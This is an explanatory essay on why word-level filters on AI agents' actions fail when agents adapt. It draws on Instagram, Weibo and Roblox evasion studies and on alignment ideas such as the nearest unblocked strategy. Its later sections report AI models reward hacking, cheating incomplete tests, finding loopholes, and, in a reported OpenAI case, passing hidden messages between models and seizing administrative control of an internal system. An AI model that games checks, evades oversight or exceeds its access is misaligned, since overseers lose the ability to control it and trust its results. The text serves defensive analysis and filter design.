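# Why word-level filters on AI agents' actions fail when the agent adapts

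## What is a word-level filter on an agent's actions?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a program until its tests pass; other agents update customer records or pay invoices. These actions change things outside the conversation, so the people who run agents add checks that run before an action is carried out. The simplest check is a word-level filter, or lexical filter, which compares the text of an action with a list of words or patterns and allows or refuses the action depending on whether it finds a match.

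Online services used word lists long before agents existed, and the lists sometimes blocked harmless text. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter kept people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Agents add a second problem, because an agent whose action is blocked usually still has its task and can propose a different action.

### From the model's text to the machine

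A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, turns that text into action. Engineers often call the host a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus its harness.

Suppose a person asks a coding agent why a program's tests fail. The host sends the model this request along with descriptions of the available tools, one of which runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the tool and gives its arguments, in this case the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The host extracts the tool name and arguments and decides whether to run the command. If it does, it adds the output to the conversation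 and sends the conversation back to the model. After processing the test failure, the model might reply with another call, perhaps to open a file. The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call or the host reaches a limit.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The filter sits between the request and its execution. The action has not yet changed anything in the world, so the filter can check only the model's wording.

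### Deny, ask, allow

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, is a typical example. Anthropic's documentation describes three lists of rules. Deny rules block an action, ask rules require a person's approval, and allow rules let it run without approval. The host checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. An administrator who denies every command of a cloud provider's program therefore cannot make an exception for the one that only lists files.

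A typical rule names a tool and a pattern, in which an asterisk stands for any text. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers the test command with any options after it. Before checking a chain of commands against the rules, the host splits it into its parts. A deny rule applies if any part matches, and the chain runs without asking for approval only if every part is permitted. The host enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can affect what the model attempts but not what the rules allow.

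When an action matches none of Claude Code's rules, what happens to it depends largely on the session's permission mode. Anthropic gives the full order of checks for developers who build their own agents on the same software: the developer's own scripts run first, then the deny rules, the ask rules, the permission mode, the allow rules, and finally a function in which the developer decides whatever is left. In the most permissive mode, the host approves nearly everything that no deny or ask rule has caught, so the lists work as a denylist, which names what the host refuses and permits the rest. In a mode meant for locked-down agents with nobody watching, the host refuses nearly everything that would otherwise have prompted a question, so the lists work as an allowlist, which names what the host permits and refuses the rest. Ordinary use lies between the two, with some actions going to a person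 or, in what Claude Code calls auto mode, to a second model.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, its coding agent Codex sorts commands into allow, prompt and forbidden by their opening words, and the strictest matching rule wins. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, Copilot's command-line agent runs read-only actions without asking but asks before it modifies anything, and a deny rule overrides even an approval that the user has saved. The system described in Docker's *Permissions* has the same three lists as Claude Code but checks allow before ask, so a command on both lists runs without the approval prompt that Claude Code would show.

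Agents also differ in how much they rely on these patterns. Barbaste and colleagues found one agent, about a hundred lines long, whose only standing protections were limits on steps, cost and the like. Another, Hermes, had 47 patterns for dangerous commands and twelve more that stayed in force even after the user switched approvals off. Claude Code and Codex had both settled on applying fixed rules first, then a model that classifies the action, then a person or the operating system as a backstop.

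### Text, meaning, resulting state

A word-level filter only compares strings of characters, even if the host carefully cleans up the command first. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule for a command covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A semantic filter checks what a proposed action means. Usually another AI model reads the action and judges what it would do, so rewording the action won't necessarily get it past the filter. The verdict is still a prediction, because the filter makes it before the action runs, from the request and whatever context the host supplies.

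An outcome-based limit restricts the resulting state of the world, whatever action would produce it. The operating system enforces some of these limits, such as the boundary in OpenAI's *Sandbox* on the files and network connections that any command can reach. Others compare states directly. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. Before the action runs, the application lists the lasting changes it accepts. In this case, the only one is that the invoice's status goes from pending to paid. The host then makes the update reversibly and records the changes that actually took place. It makes the update permanent only if the record is complete and matches the list exactly, including the number of times each change occurs, so an approved change that happens twice fails the test.

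Now suppose the database automatically adds a notification whenever somebody pays an invoice. E then contains an item that A lacks, so the host undoes both changes. A word list would not have caught this, because the command was the approved one and the database reported success. For this check to work, somebody must state the acceptable changes beforehand, and the host must be able to see every change that occurs. If the host cannot establish that it has seen them all, Zhang and colleagues class the outcome as indeterminate, and the workflow does not continue automatically.

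An intermediate approach is to filter tools by their declared effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives every tool one of four effects: it computes something from its inputs, reads the state of the world, writes in a way that someone can correct later, or destroys something permanently. A host can then require confirmation before every destructive call, whatever the tool's name. This works well for tools that do one thing but badly for a shell because, as GitHub puts it, "a shell command can do anything your user account can do". If the shell were labelled destructive, a person would have to confirm even harmless file listings, and any milder label would be false.

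### A rule against "delete"

Suppose a host's owner wants to prevent files from being deleted, and the host's only filter blocks any command containing the word "delete". An agent revising a customer manual searches it for "delete" to find the passage on deleting an account. The filter blocks the search, even though it wouldn't change any files. Later, the agent proposes running a command called "remove" on an old draft. The filter allows the command, which deletes the draft.

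| Proposed action | Contains "delete"? | Would a file disappear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old draft | Yes | Yes | Correct refusal |
| Search the manual for "delete" | Yes | No | False positive |
| Remove the old draft | No | Yes | False negative |
| List the drafts | No | No | Correct permission |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that a filter refuses, and the false negative rate is the share of forbidden actions that it lets through. An action is permitted or forbidden according to what the owner wants. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of which are forbidden because they would make a file disappear. The filter refuses 8 of those 10 because they contain the blocked word, and it refuses 9 of the 90 permitted actions for the same reason. The false negative rate is then 2 in 10, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 9 in 90, or 10%.

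Adding "remove" to the list would lower the first figure and raise the second, since searches for "remove" would now fail too. Joshi traces this trade-off to how a host reads commands. The host must read a command exactly as the machine will to approve it safely, but it must catch anything that might be dangerous to refuse safely, and a single reading cannot do both. A host can use a strict reading for approvals and a loose one for refusals, though this leads to more questions about odd but harmless commands. Spacing also affects what a filter matches. In Anthropic's documentation, a pattern for `ls`, the command that lists files, also matches the unrelated program `lsof` if there is no space before the asterisk.

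### Who or what adapts

Both error rates describe a fixed batch of actions, but an agent's actions may change. An adaptive optimizer is a process that changes its behaviour in response to feedback to score better on a goal. It can be the agent in the middle of a task, the training that produced the model, or a team of developers choosing between versions.

Within a session, an agent gets feedback when an action is refused. When a person refuses an action in Claude Code and types a reason, the host passes the reason to the model, which continues working; a refusal without a comment normally ends the turn. The host's designer therefore has some control over whether the agent makes a second attempt. Joshi, who built one host and tested ten others by hand, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. Joshi suggests either a message identifying who refused and, for hard rules, forbidding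 workarounds, or a cut-off after several refusals, though the right number is an open question. This advice is an engineer's judgement, with no measured rate of retries or workarounds to support it.

Training works over a longer timescale and forms lasting habits. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably and recovers from errors more gracefully as a result. A filter's refusal can reach the model in the same form as an error message so, by inference, the habit of recovering from errors may well extend to refusals, even without training examples about filters. If a filter had been running during training, runs whose wording happened to pass would have succeeded more often, and training would have made the model more likely to use that wording.

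Developers adapt agents too, by keeping whichever version finishes more tasks. Sometimes they automate this. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that revises parts of the host based on earlier runs. It started from a host with only a shell and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The gains came from changes to the tools, the memory and the code between the model and its tools, not from changes to the prompt alone. If a filter blocks one common wording during such a process, a version that tends to use another wording will complete more tasks, and the developers may keep it without asking why it did better.

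Only a retry within a session could involve the agent planning, as it acts, to get around the filter, and even a retry doesn't require such a plan. After "delete" is blocked, a model may propose the next most common command for the job, much as it would try another spelling after mistyping a file name. If the agent adapted through training or selection, it did so before the session began. It proposes wording that passes on the first attempt, so the log shows no refusal and nothing that looks like evasion.

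### What counts as failure

In the example of ten actions that would each make a file disappear, the filter refused eight. If the agent responds to each refusal by proposing the same action under the other name, the filter will have faced eighteen forbidden actions and passed ten. Its false negative rate rises from 20% to 56%, although the rule hasn't changed. Counted by files, the result is worse, because all ten are gone. A report that the filter stopped eight deletions would be accurate as a count of refused actions, but it would wrongly imply that eight files survived.

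When an agent adapts, the failure that matters is the forbidden effect occurring even though the filter works exactly as written. Bugs in the host are a separate problem, which a programmer can fix without changing any rule. Joshi checked one host, the author's own, against thirty requirements for sound behaviour. It met eleven and failed fourteen, and five remained untested. Fixing such bugs would not help the owner of the "delete" rule, whose host applied the rule correctly.

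Whether a substitution is a failure depends on what the owner wanted to prevent. OpenAI advises people who forbid a command to name an alternative in the refusal where they can, and its example steers the agent from one text-search program to another. An agent that switches has done what the owner asked, since the owner objected only to the program. The owner of the "delete" rule wanted to protect the files, so switching to another command that removes them defeats the rule's purpose.

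## How do people get around banned words, and how quickly?

An agent that tries a second command after its host blocks the first is doing what social media users have done for years. When a platform bans a word, users often switch to a lexical variant, an altered form that readers still understand. Researchers have counted these variants on Instagram and measured how long posts on the Chinese service Weibo last before the platform deletes them.

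In spring 2012, Instagram acted against hashtags that promote eating disorders. Hashtags are labels that users attach to posts so that other people can find them by searching. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, the university's account of its researchers' work, users could still post the banned tags, but the tags no longer turned up in search results. Other tags stayed searchable behind a warning with links to sources of help. A variant of a banned tag was therefore useful only if it was not on the list and was easy enough for like-minded strangers to guess.

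### From 17 tags to hundreds

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) was the first large quantitative study of what happened next, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) reused the collection and described how the team had built it.

The researchers could not look up a banned tag directly, so they began with nine related tags that Instagram still allowed. They collected posts carrying those tags for 30 days and listed the 222 most popular tags that promoted eating disorders. They removed ambiguous tags and tags about recovery, then used the remaining 72 to find 6.5 million posts. They checked the 200 most popular tags in this larger collection by hand and found 17 that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning. To find the variants, they searched for tags that loosely resembled one of the 17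 and judged the matches by hand. They found 672 variants, an average of about 40 for each original tag, with 107 for one tag. About half of the posts in the final set carried a variant and none of the original tags.

Chancellor and colleagues found that the variants grew more complex over time. Stewart and colleagues measured complexity as the smallest number of single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn the original tag into the variant. The first misspelling in their paper's title is one edit away from the correct word, and the second is two.

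| Edits from the original tag | Number of different variants | Posts with at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The growth came from the heavily altered tags. In Stewart and colleagues' statistical model, the odds that a post carried a four-edit variant rose by about 4% a week, enough to double roughly every 17 weeks. One-edit variants became slightly less common over time.

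The number of edits is a crude measure of how well a tag is disguised, though. Two of the three most common three-edit variants only add characters to the end of a banned tag, so a rule covering every tag that begins with the banned one would have caught both. Presumably they worked because Instagram's list matched only whole tags, so users didn't need a better disguise.

Georgia Tech reports that posts with the new tags also received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, attributed this to search, because after the ban somebody looking for one tag would find dozens of similar ones, and so more posts to view. Stewart and colleagues later compared posts by the same member, allowing for the number of tags on each post, and found that the presence of a variant did not by itself predict more likes or comments. Each further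 edit predicted slightly more likes but no more comments, and the model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in likes. The original gap may therefore reflect who used the variants, and how many tags they added, more than any benefit from the ban. That weakens the claim in Georgia Tech's headline that banning words made matters worse.

### New members did most of the respelling

Stewart and colleagues also looked at which members used the variants. They counted people as newcomers for ten weeks after their first post with one of the tags, and as committed if their posts spanned at least ten weeks. Committed newcomers did the most to spread the variants, and were about 5% more likely to use one than newcomers who soon left. Members drifted back towards the standard spellings as they stayed on, but the community as a whole kept moving away from them because new people kept arriving with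 more variants and more heavily altered ones.

Stevie Chancellor, who led the first study, told Georgia Tech that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". That is hard to believe of longer-standing members, since they drifted back to standard spellings.

The pattern is also odd if the variants were only a way around the ban, because experienced members should then have used them most. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have adopted extreme spellings to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Another possibility is that many of them were returning members who used more heavily disguised tags under new names after Instagram closed their old accounts. The researchers could not decide between these explanations because they could see when a member first used one of the tags, but not when that person had joined Instagram. If returning members account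 for the pattern, it is evidence that people learned from enforcement, but if newcomers wanted to belong or stand out, much of the change was fashion within the group and not a response to the ban.

Counting tags also misses untagged posts, which a ban on tags doesn't block. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, found material promoting eating disorders without searching by tag. Users had devised other signals to identify themselves to one another, and the platforms' recommendation systems recirculated the posts. Nobody knows how common untagged posts were in the community that Chancellor and colleagues studied, because they collected posts by tag.

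### Homophones on Weibo

Instagram's users invented their own variants, but *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) generated them with a program and tested them on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Weibo users already replaced some censored words with homophones, which sound the same but use different written characters. A censor can easily add a popular homophone to the list, so the researchers wanted each word's replacement to vary.

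This works well in Mandarin because so many characters share a sound. The 12,166 characters in the researchers' sample had only 419 basic sounds, ignoring tone. For each character in a censored word, the program looked up others with the same sound and combined them into possible replacements. It ranked these by how common their characters were and picked one at random from the top 20. Common characters are familiar to readers and appear in many unrelated posts, which a censor would also block by banning the replacement. The program shortened words of four or more characters because long strings are rare, so a censor could ban them without affecting many other users.

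The researchers then took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once in its original wording and once with homophones. They checked each post every minute for 48 hours to see whether it was still visible.

| What happened to the posts | Original wording | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 | 576 |
| Disappeared while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
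| Disappeared along with the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Slightly more homophone versions than originals reached the site, and the difference was statistically significant. After 48 hours, the two versions had fared about equally. In the study's best-known result, which covers only posts that disappeared while the account stayed active, the homophone versions lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours.

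That comparison leaves out most of the censored original posts. Of the 226 that appeared and then disappeared, 195 did so when Weibo blocked or froze the account, so the 1.3-hour average covers only 31 posts. The homophone average covers 177 of 239. We can fairly conclude that homophones delayed the deletion of individual posts, but the threefold figure may not hold for censored posts in general.

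The researchers also recruited native Chinese speakers online to read the altered posts, with three readers for each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty understanding the content. They were less successful at recovering the censored words. Readers guessed all of the words in about 30% of readings and at least half in about 60%. The instructions had told them to expect homophones, and somebody scrolling past would not have that warning. However, an author's regular followers would probably know more about the subject than a hired reader did.

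Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues searched 11.7 million posts from Weibo's public feed for the homophones to estimate how many unrelated posts a censor would block by banning them. On average, a homophone of a censored word appeared in 5,510 of the posts. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so that rate implies roughly 47,000 false positives per censored word per day. For all 422 censored words in the study, the total is nearly 20 million posts, or about 20% of the day's traffic.

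This figure is rough. Adding up the matches for each word counts a post twice if it matches two words, so the total is too high. Averaging over replacements makes the figure too low, because a censor would have to ban every replacement, not just a typical one. If Weibo had people check the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, each word would take more than 15 hours of work a day.

### How long censored posts last

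Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, provide the most detailed timings of deletions on Weibo. They checked the accounts of about 3,500 users once a minute from 20 July to 8 September 2012 and collected 2.38 million posts. When a post disappeared, they requested it again and read the error message. One message meant Weibo had removed the post. The other could mean that either Weibo or the user had deleted it, so they mostly set those cases aside.

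About 5% of Weibo's deletions came within 8 minutes of posting, almost 30% within 30 minutes, and more than 90% within a day. Deleted posts most often lasted 5 to 10 minutes, but some lasted far longer, and the researchers found no point at which deletions stopped. They warn that an average is a poor summary of a distribution with such a long tail. The same caution applies to the homophone experiment, where the standard deviation for the altered posts was 5.51 hours, larger than the average, so a few long-lived posts may account for much of the difference.

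These timings come from users whom Weibo often censored. Zhu and colleagues started with 25 users who posted about sensitive subjects, then added people whom those users had reposted and who had lost more than five posts to censorship. They did not separate posts containing altered words from the rest, so their figures show only how fast Weibo's censors worked in 2012. Only the homophone experiment shows what difference altering a word made.

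### TikTok and Roblox

More recent studies cover platforms where machine-learning systems do much of the filtering. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 British users of the video service. About 13% said TikTok had removed something they posted. About 14% suspected it of suppressing their posts by leaving them up but showing them to few people. Around half of those who suspected suppression had never had a post removed.

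People's beliefs about the filter did not closely follow their own experiences. Nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok censors posts about social justice, although no nonbinary respondent reported losing such a post. On average, respondents also thought that the filter caught swear words and political content, but doubted that the published rules forbade either. Ungless and colleagues do not report whether anyone reworded a post, or how soon, but their results suggest that some users may be avoiding a filter they know only by reputation. If so, a variant of a word could spread even if the platform had never banned the original.

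TikTok users have to guess at suppression, but on Roblox, a games platform popular with children, the chat filter replaces blocked text with a row of hash marks, so users know immediately that it was blocked. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat from four games in 2024 and 2025. The recordings contained 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, and the filter had masked all or part of 88,273 of them, about 4%.

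The researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 people, each of whom had at least seven masked messages, to see what users did after the filter caught them. These users often sent a modified version within the next few lines, and some tried one alternative after another. The most common pattern relied less on altered spelling than on the fact that the filter checked each message separately. The filter sometimes masked whole phrases, and Roblox says it uses AI to take account of context, so users evidently keep retrying even when a filter is more than a word list.

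Kaushik and Hasan give no overall rate of evasion. They stopped adding users once further cases revealed no new kinds of behaviour, which is a good way to catalogue techniques but not to measure how often people use them. The cutoff of seven masked messages also excludes anyone who gave up after one or two, so the sample can't show how often a masked message leads to a retry.

### Three measures of speed

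These studies measure different intervals. The time to the first variant is how long it takes, after a ban or a single refusal, for an altered form to get through. The time to wide adoption starts at the same point and ends when many people use that form. The survival time of a post is how long it stays up before it is deleted.

| Study | Time to first variant | Time to wide adoption | Survival time of a post |
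|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram tags, 2011–2014 | No figure | No figure; odds of a four-edit variant doubled about every 17 weeks | Not measured |
| Weibo deletions, 2012 | Not measured | Not measured | Almost 30% of deletions within 30 minutes, over 90% within a day |
| Weibo homophones, 2015 | Not applicable, since a program made the variants | Not measured | 3.94 hours, against 1.3 for originals, among posts deleted from active accounts |
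| TikTok survey, 2024 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Roblox chat, 2024–2025 | Often within a few lines; no average | Not measured | Not measured |

Nobody has measured how long Instagram's users took to produce a first variant. Instagram never announced the exact date of its ban, so the researchers estimated it as 1 April 2012, and they tracked posts by the week. Stewart and colleagues show that one week after that date, newcomers' tags were already more heavily altered than those of established members. But some variants were older than the ban, so their use a week later doesn't show how quickly anyone reacted to it.

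The Roblox recordings come closest to timing an individual's reaction. Kaushik and Hasan did not time the retries, but the recordings contain about 100 lines a minute from all players together, so a retry a few lines later probably came within a minute or two. This is an estimate of the time to the next attempt, whether or not it got through.

No study sets a threshold for wide adoption and reports when a variant crossed it. The nearest substitute is the 17-week doubling time on Instagram, which describes four-edit variants as a group. It comes from a model that assumes steady growth over nearly four years, including the period before the ban. Stewart and colleagues also fitted a second model, which grouped members by how long they stayed active and implies a doubling time of about 20 weeks. Either way, the change took months. One person can try a new spelling of a tag immediately, but it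 helps them find other people only once those people know it too.

How long a post stays up depends as much on the censor as on the variant it uses. It may last for hours because the filter didn't detect the variant, or because nobody had reviewed the post yet.

### How much of the variation is evasion?

Some of the Instagram variants were ordinary words, not attempts to get around the filter. The three most common one-edit variants include the adjective "bulimic" and the plural "eatingdisorders", which count as variants because each differs by one letter from a tag that Instagram had restricted. One-edit variants appeared in 41% of the posts, so everyday grammar may account for a good share of the total.

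Many of the variants also seem to predate Instagram's April 2012 ban. Across the whole collection, 51.9% of posts contained at least one variant, and the average frequency rose by 13.1 percentage points after the ban. If Stewart and colleagues calculated both figures on the same basis, roughly two in five posts already contained a variant before the ban.

The best evidence that the ban changed behaviour comes from a comparison with Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. Stewart and colleagues collected 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the original tags or a known variant. Only 15.0% of the tweets had a variant, and that share did not change significantly after Instagram's ban. The platforms differed most in their share of heavily altered tags. Only 23 tweets (0.6%) contained a variant more than one edit from the original, while on Instagram four-edit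 variants alone appeared in 10.4% of posts. Twitter's length limit doesn't explain the difference, because those 23 tweets averaged only half the maximum length.

This comparison has weaknesses. The researchers built their list of variants from Instagram posts, so it would miss any spelling used only on Twitter. They had only three months of tweets from before the ban, and the two platforms attracted somewhat different users. Even so, a general fashion for creative spelling would probably have left more than 23 heavily altered tags in the Twitter sample. The ban is a convincing explanation for the growth of heavily altered variants on Instagram, but a much weaker one for the 52% of posts with a variant of any kind, since in many of those the variant was just an ordinary word.

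Word lists were only one part of Weibo's censorship. In the homophone experiment, Weibo rejected just seven of the 608 original posts at submission, although it had censored all of them before. A post could therefore usually pass the first check with its original words intact. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors may have been lenient because the new accounts had no followers and many of the topics were out of date.

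In *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020) similarly found that of about 41,000 posts with sensitive keywords from late 2018, Weibo censored only 952. They collected the posts from Weibo's search pages, which would not have shown posts rejected at submission, so the full rate of censorship was probably higher. Still, a keyword alone did not determine whether a public post was deleted. Ng and colleagues suspect that software made the deletions in the first half hour and people made the later ones, though they present this as a hypothesis. If they are right, a homophone that delays deletion by a few hours may get a post past the software but leave it for a human reviewer to delete. That would fit the experiment's finding that the altered posts did no better in the end.

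Users are not good at guessing what Weibo will remove, either. In a study by Ng and colleagues, participants predicted censorship for 24% of the posts that Weibo had censored and 16% of those it had not. People who misjudge censorship this often will disguise some posts that were never at risk.

Other errors lead researchers to underestimate evasion, because they can count only the variants they recognise. Stewart and colleagues say they may have missed some because the ban kept them from searching for the original tags. Kaushik and Hasan used a language model to pick out unsafe Roblox conversations for their wider review, and in a test on 2,000 conversations it found only 71% of those that people had labelled unsafe. They also say they may not have understood all of the players' slang. To avoid counting the same message twice, their software discarded any line that was more than 85% similar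 to another, so it could have dropped a retry that changed a single letter of a long message.

These counts don't show why a person chose a given spelling. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, asked Weibo users about their motives. Of the 523 users whose answers they analysed, 79% said Weibo had censored them. About 90% said they censored themselves, which the questionnaire defined broadly enough to include choosing how to say something, and 57% gave getting past the censorship as a reason. The sample probably overstates how common this is, because the researchers spread the questionnaire partly through their own Weibo accounts, two of which Weibo then suspended, and it attracted many people who were angry about censorship. About 70% of the respondents were between 18 and 24.

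Respondents considered satire, acronyms and homophones the most effective ways around the censors. Researchers might be able to find and count the altered words in acronyms and homophones, but a satirical post may contain no banned word or variant of one, so it would not appear in any of these totals.

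## Why does blocking words leave the goal within reach?

Weibo users can use satire to make a point without a banned word. Similarly, an agent can often get the same result as a blocked command by using a different one. Whether a word-level filter prevents that result depends on how many other ways to get it the agent can find, and on what it could do instead.

### Text and effect

A lexical filter allows or refuses an action based only on its text. The action's effect is the change it makes to the machine, which depends on both the text and the machine's state before the action runs. The owner objects to certain effects. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines an agent's denylist in much the same way, with rules that match the surface form of a command, while the command's operation depends on what happens when it runs.

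The state *s* appears in the second function but not in the first. A request to run a clean-up script may be harmless or destructive depending on what the script contains that day, yet the filter has to give the same verdict both times (a difficulty for any filter that decides from the text alone, even one that judges meaning). The larger problem is that many texts can have the same effect. The filter protects the owner only if it refuses every route to a forbidden effect that the agent can find. If *F* is the set of actions within the agent's reach, the condition is:

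for every *a* in *F*, if *e*(*a*, *s*) is in *H*, then *f*(*a*) = refuse.

When a route consists of several actions, the filter must refuse at least one of them, even if each looks harmless by itself.

Real lists seldom meet this condition. Chen and Lin surveyed 1,709 denylists and found that, depending on the kind of file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one other way to perform it.

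The set *F* also grows as models improve, so a list that is complete for one model may be incomplete for its successor. Some developers automate the search. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, its developers had an agent look for shortcuts in their training tasks, tightened the environments in response to what it found, and ran it again. This is a sensible way to work toward meeting the condition, but it covers only the routes that this agent can find.

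### Ten routes and one alternative

Suppose ten routes lead to a forbidden effect. The best is worth 10.0 to the agent, the next 9.9, and so on down to 9.1. A permitted action that avoids the effect but does the job less well is worth 6. These numbers represent the agent's tendency to choose one action over another, and the agent need not calculate them. The tendency may come from its instructions or from whatever its training rewarded.

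| What the owner does | Agent's best remaining choice | Worth to the agent | Forbidden effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Route 1 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Blocks the best route | Route 2 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Blocks the best five | Route 6 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Blocks the best nine | Route 10 | 9.1 | Yes |
| Blocks all ten | Permitted alternative | 6.0 | No |
| Charges 5 for the effect | Permitted alternative | 6.0 | No |

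The agent loses a total of 0.9 to the first nine rules, which prevent nothing, and another 3.1 to the tenth, which changes the outcome. An owner who has covered nine of the ten routes therefore has no protection, rather than the roughly 90% they might expect.

The list only has to cover the routes that the agent prefers to the permitted alternative. It could omit an eleventh route worth 5, for example, because an agent that can get 6 by permitted means would not take it.

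The charge in the last row takes 5 from the worth of any route that produces the effect. This leaves the ten routes worth between 5.0 and 4.1, all below the permitted alternative's 6. Any charge above 4 would do. The owner doesn't need to know how many routes there are, but somebody has to detect the effect however the agent produced it, which can be difficult. Even a charge that is too small to work alone reduces the number of rules needed. With a charge of 3.5, only five routes still beat the permitted alternative and a sixth ties with it, so six rules are enough.

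*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a training experiment with nearly the same structure, but with three routes instead of ten. The researchers trained a coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. After about 180 training steps, about 40% of the model's answers were cheats, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones. The researchers then copied the model and trained the copies further under different rewards, without telling them about the change.

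In three of the copies, they closed two of the weaknesses and left a different one open each time. After 60 more steps, 49% to 61% of the answers exploited the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all cheating in each copy. For another copy, they based the reward on the full tests, which any cheating program fails. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps.

This is good evidence for the argument, though the blocks were repairs to a test suite, not word filters. The full tests also did more than a penalty would, because they rewarded correct solutions as well as denying reward to cheats. The model retained what it had learned about cheating. When Beigi and colleagues restored the original reward after 80 steps, cheating climbed back to 25% in 22 steps; it had taken 164 the first time.

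An owner who raises the penalties for breaking existing rules may only delay the agent's discovery of loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained models in simulated versions of human rule systems, such as airline ticketing and drug patents, and rewarded plans that scored well under the rules. Whenever a model found a loophole, the researchers' software added a written patch that closed it, and any later plan that broke a patch earned nothing. In one set of runs, the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring by factors of up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still eventually found most of those that real regulators had once had to close.

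A likely explanation is that a good loophole avoids whatever the rules penalise, so a larger penalty rarely affects it. In the ten-route example, a blocked route is already useless to the agent, so adding a fine would change nothing. The charge of 5 works because it also applies to routes nobody thought to list.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

AI alignment researchers named this pattern before anyone wrote denylists for coding agents. The Arbital entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that ranks some option X highest. Its programmers dislike X and add a penalty that they believe excludes everything of that kind. The system may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

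The entry's main example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers attach a large penalty to heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They broaden the penalty to cover any drug the AI forces on anyone, and it plans to have a separate machine administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it. When they exclude those plans too, it designs an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After each patch the AI behaves well for a while, until it becomes capable enough to find new options. Finally, when it is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

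The AI in this story chooses drugs because they score highly on the goal it was given, not because it likes drugs or wants to defy anybody. Options with similar effects also score highly, so "nearest" means most similar in effect, not in wording. This makes a word-level filter a particularly weak patch, because two actions can have nearly the same effects even if their descriptions share no words.

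Arbital lists three preconditions. The system must search in a way that, when one option fails, may lead it to a similar one that meets the same criterion. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar options. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people want in that domain. Noughts and crosses is not rich enough, since anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that none of the others is a near-copy of the centre. Chess is rich, but checkmate defines winning exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of a good result. A coding agent with access to a shell seems to meet all three. It tries again after an error, it can choose from an enormous number of commands, and a passing test is only a stand-in for the working program its owner wants.

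In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that people were unlikely to build a system that maximises some goal minus a list of bad solutions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He took the problem as a reason to reject the design rather than try to fix it, and he may well be right about how to give an AI its goals. But developers have built many agents with denylists, which have much the same structure, with the goal in the model and the exclusions in the host.

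A case at OpenAI this year fits the pattern closely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrative control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July, then withdrew the models' access, repaired the weaknesses they had used, and continued the training. Within days, the models had found another way to pass messages through the same system. Rogero concludes that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating. That conclusion rests on serious incidents at several companies, but a collection of cases can't show how often a blocked agent simply stops.

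### Could a system learn what the patches are for?

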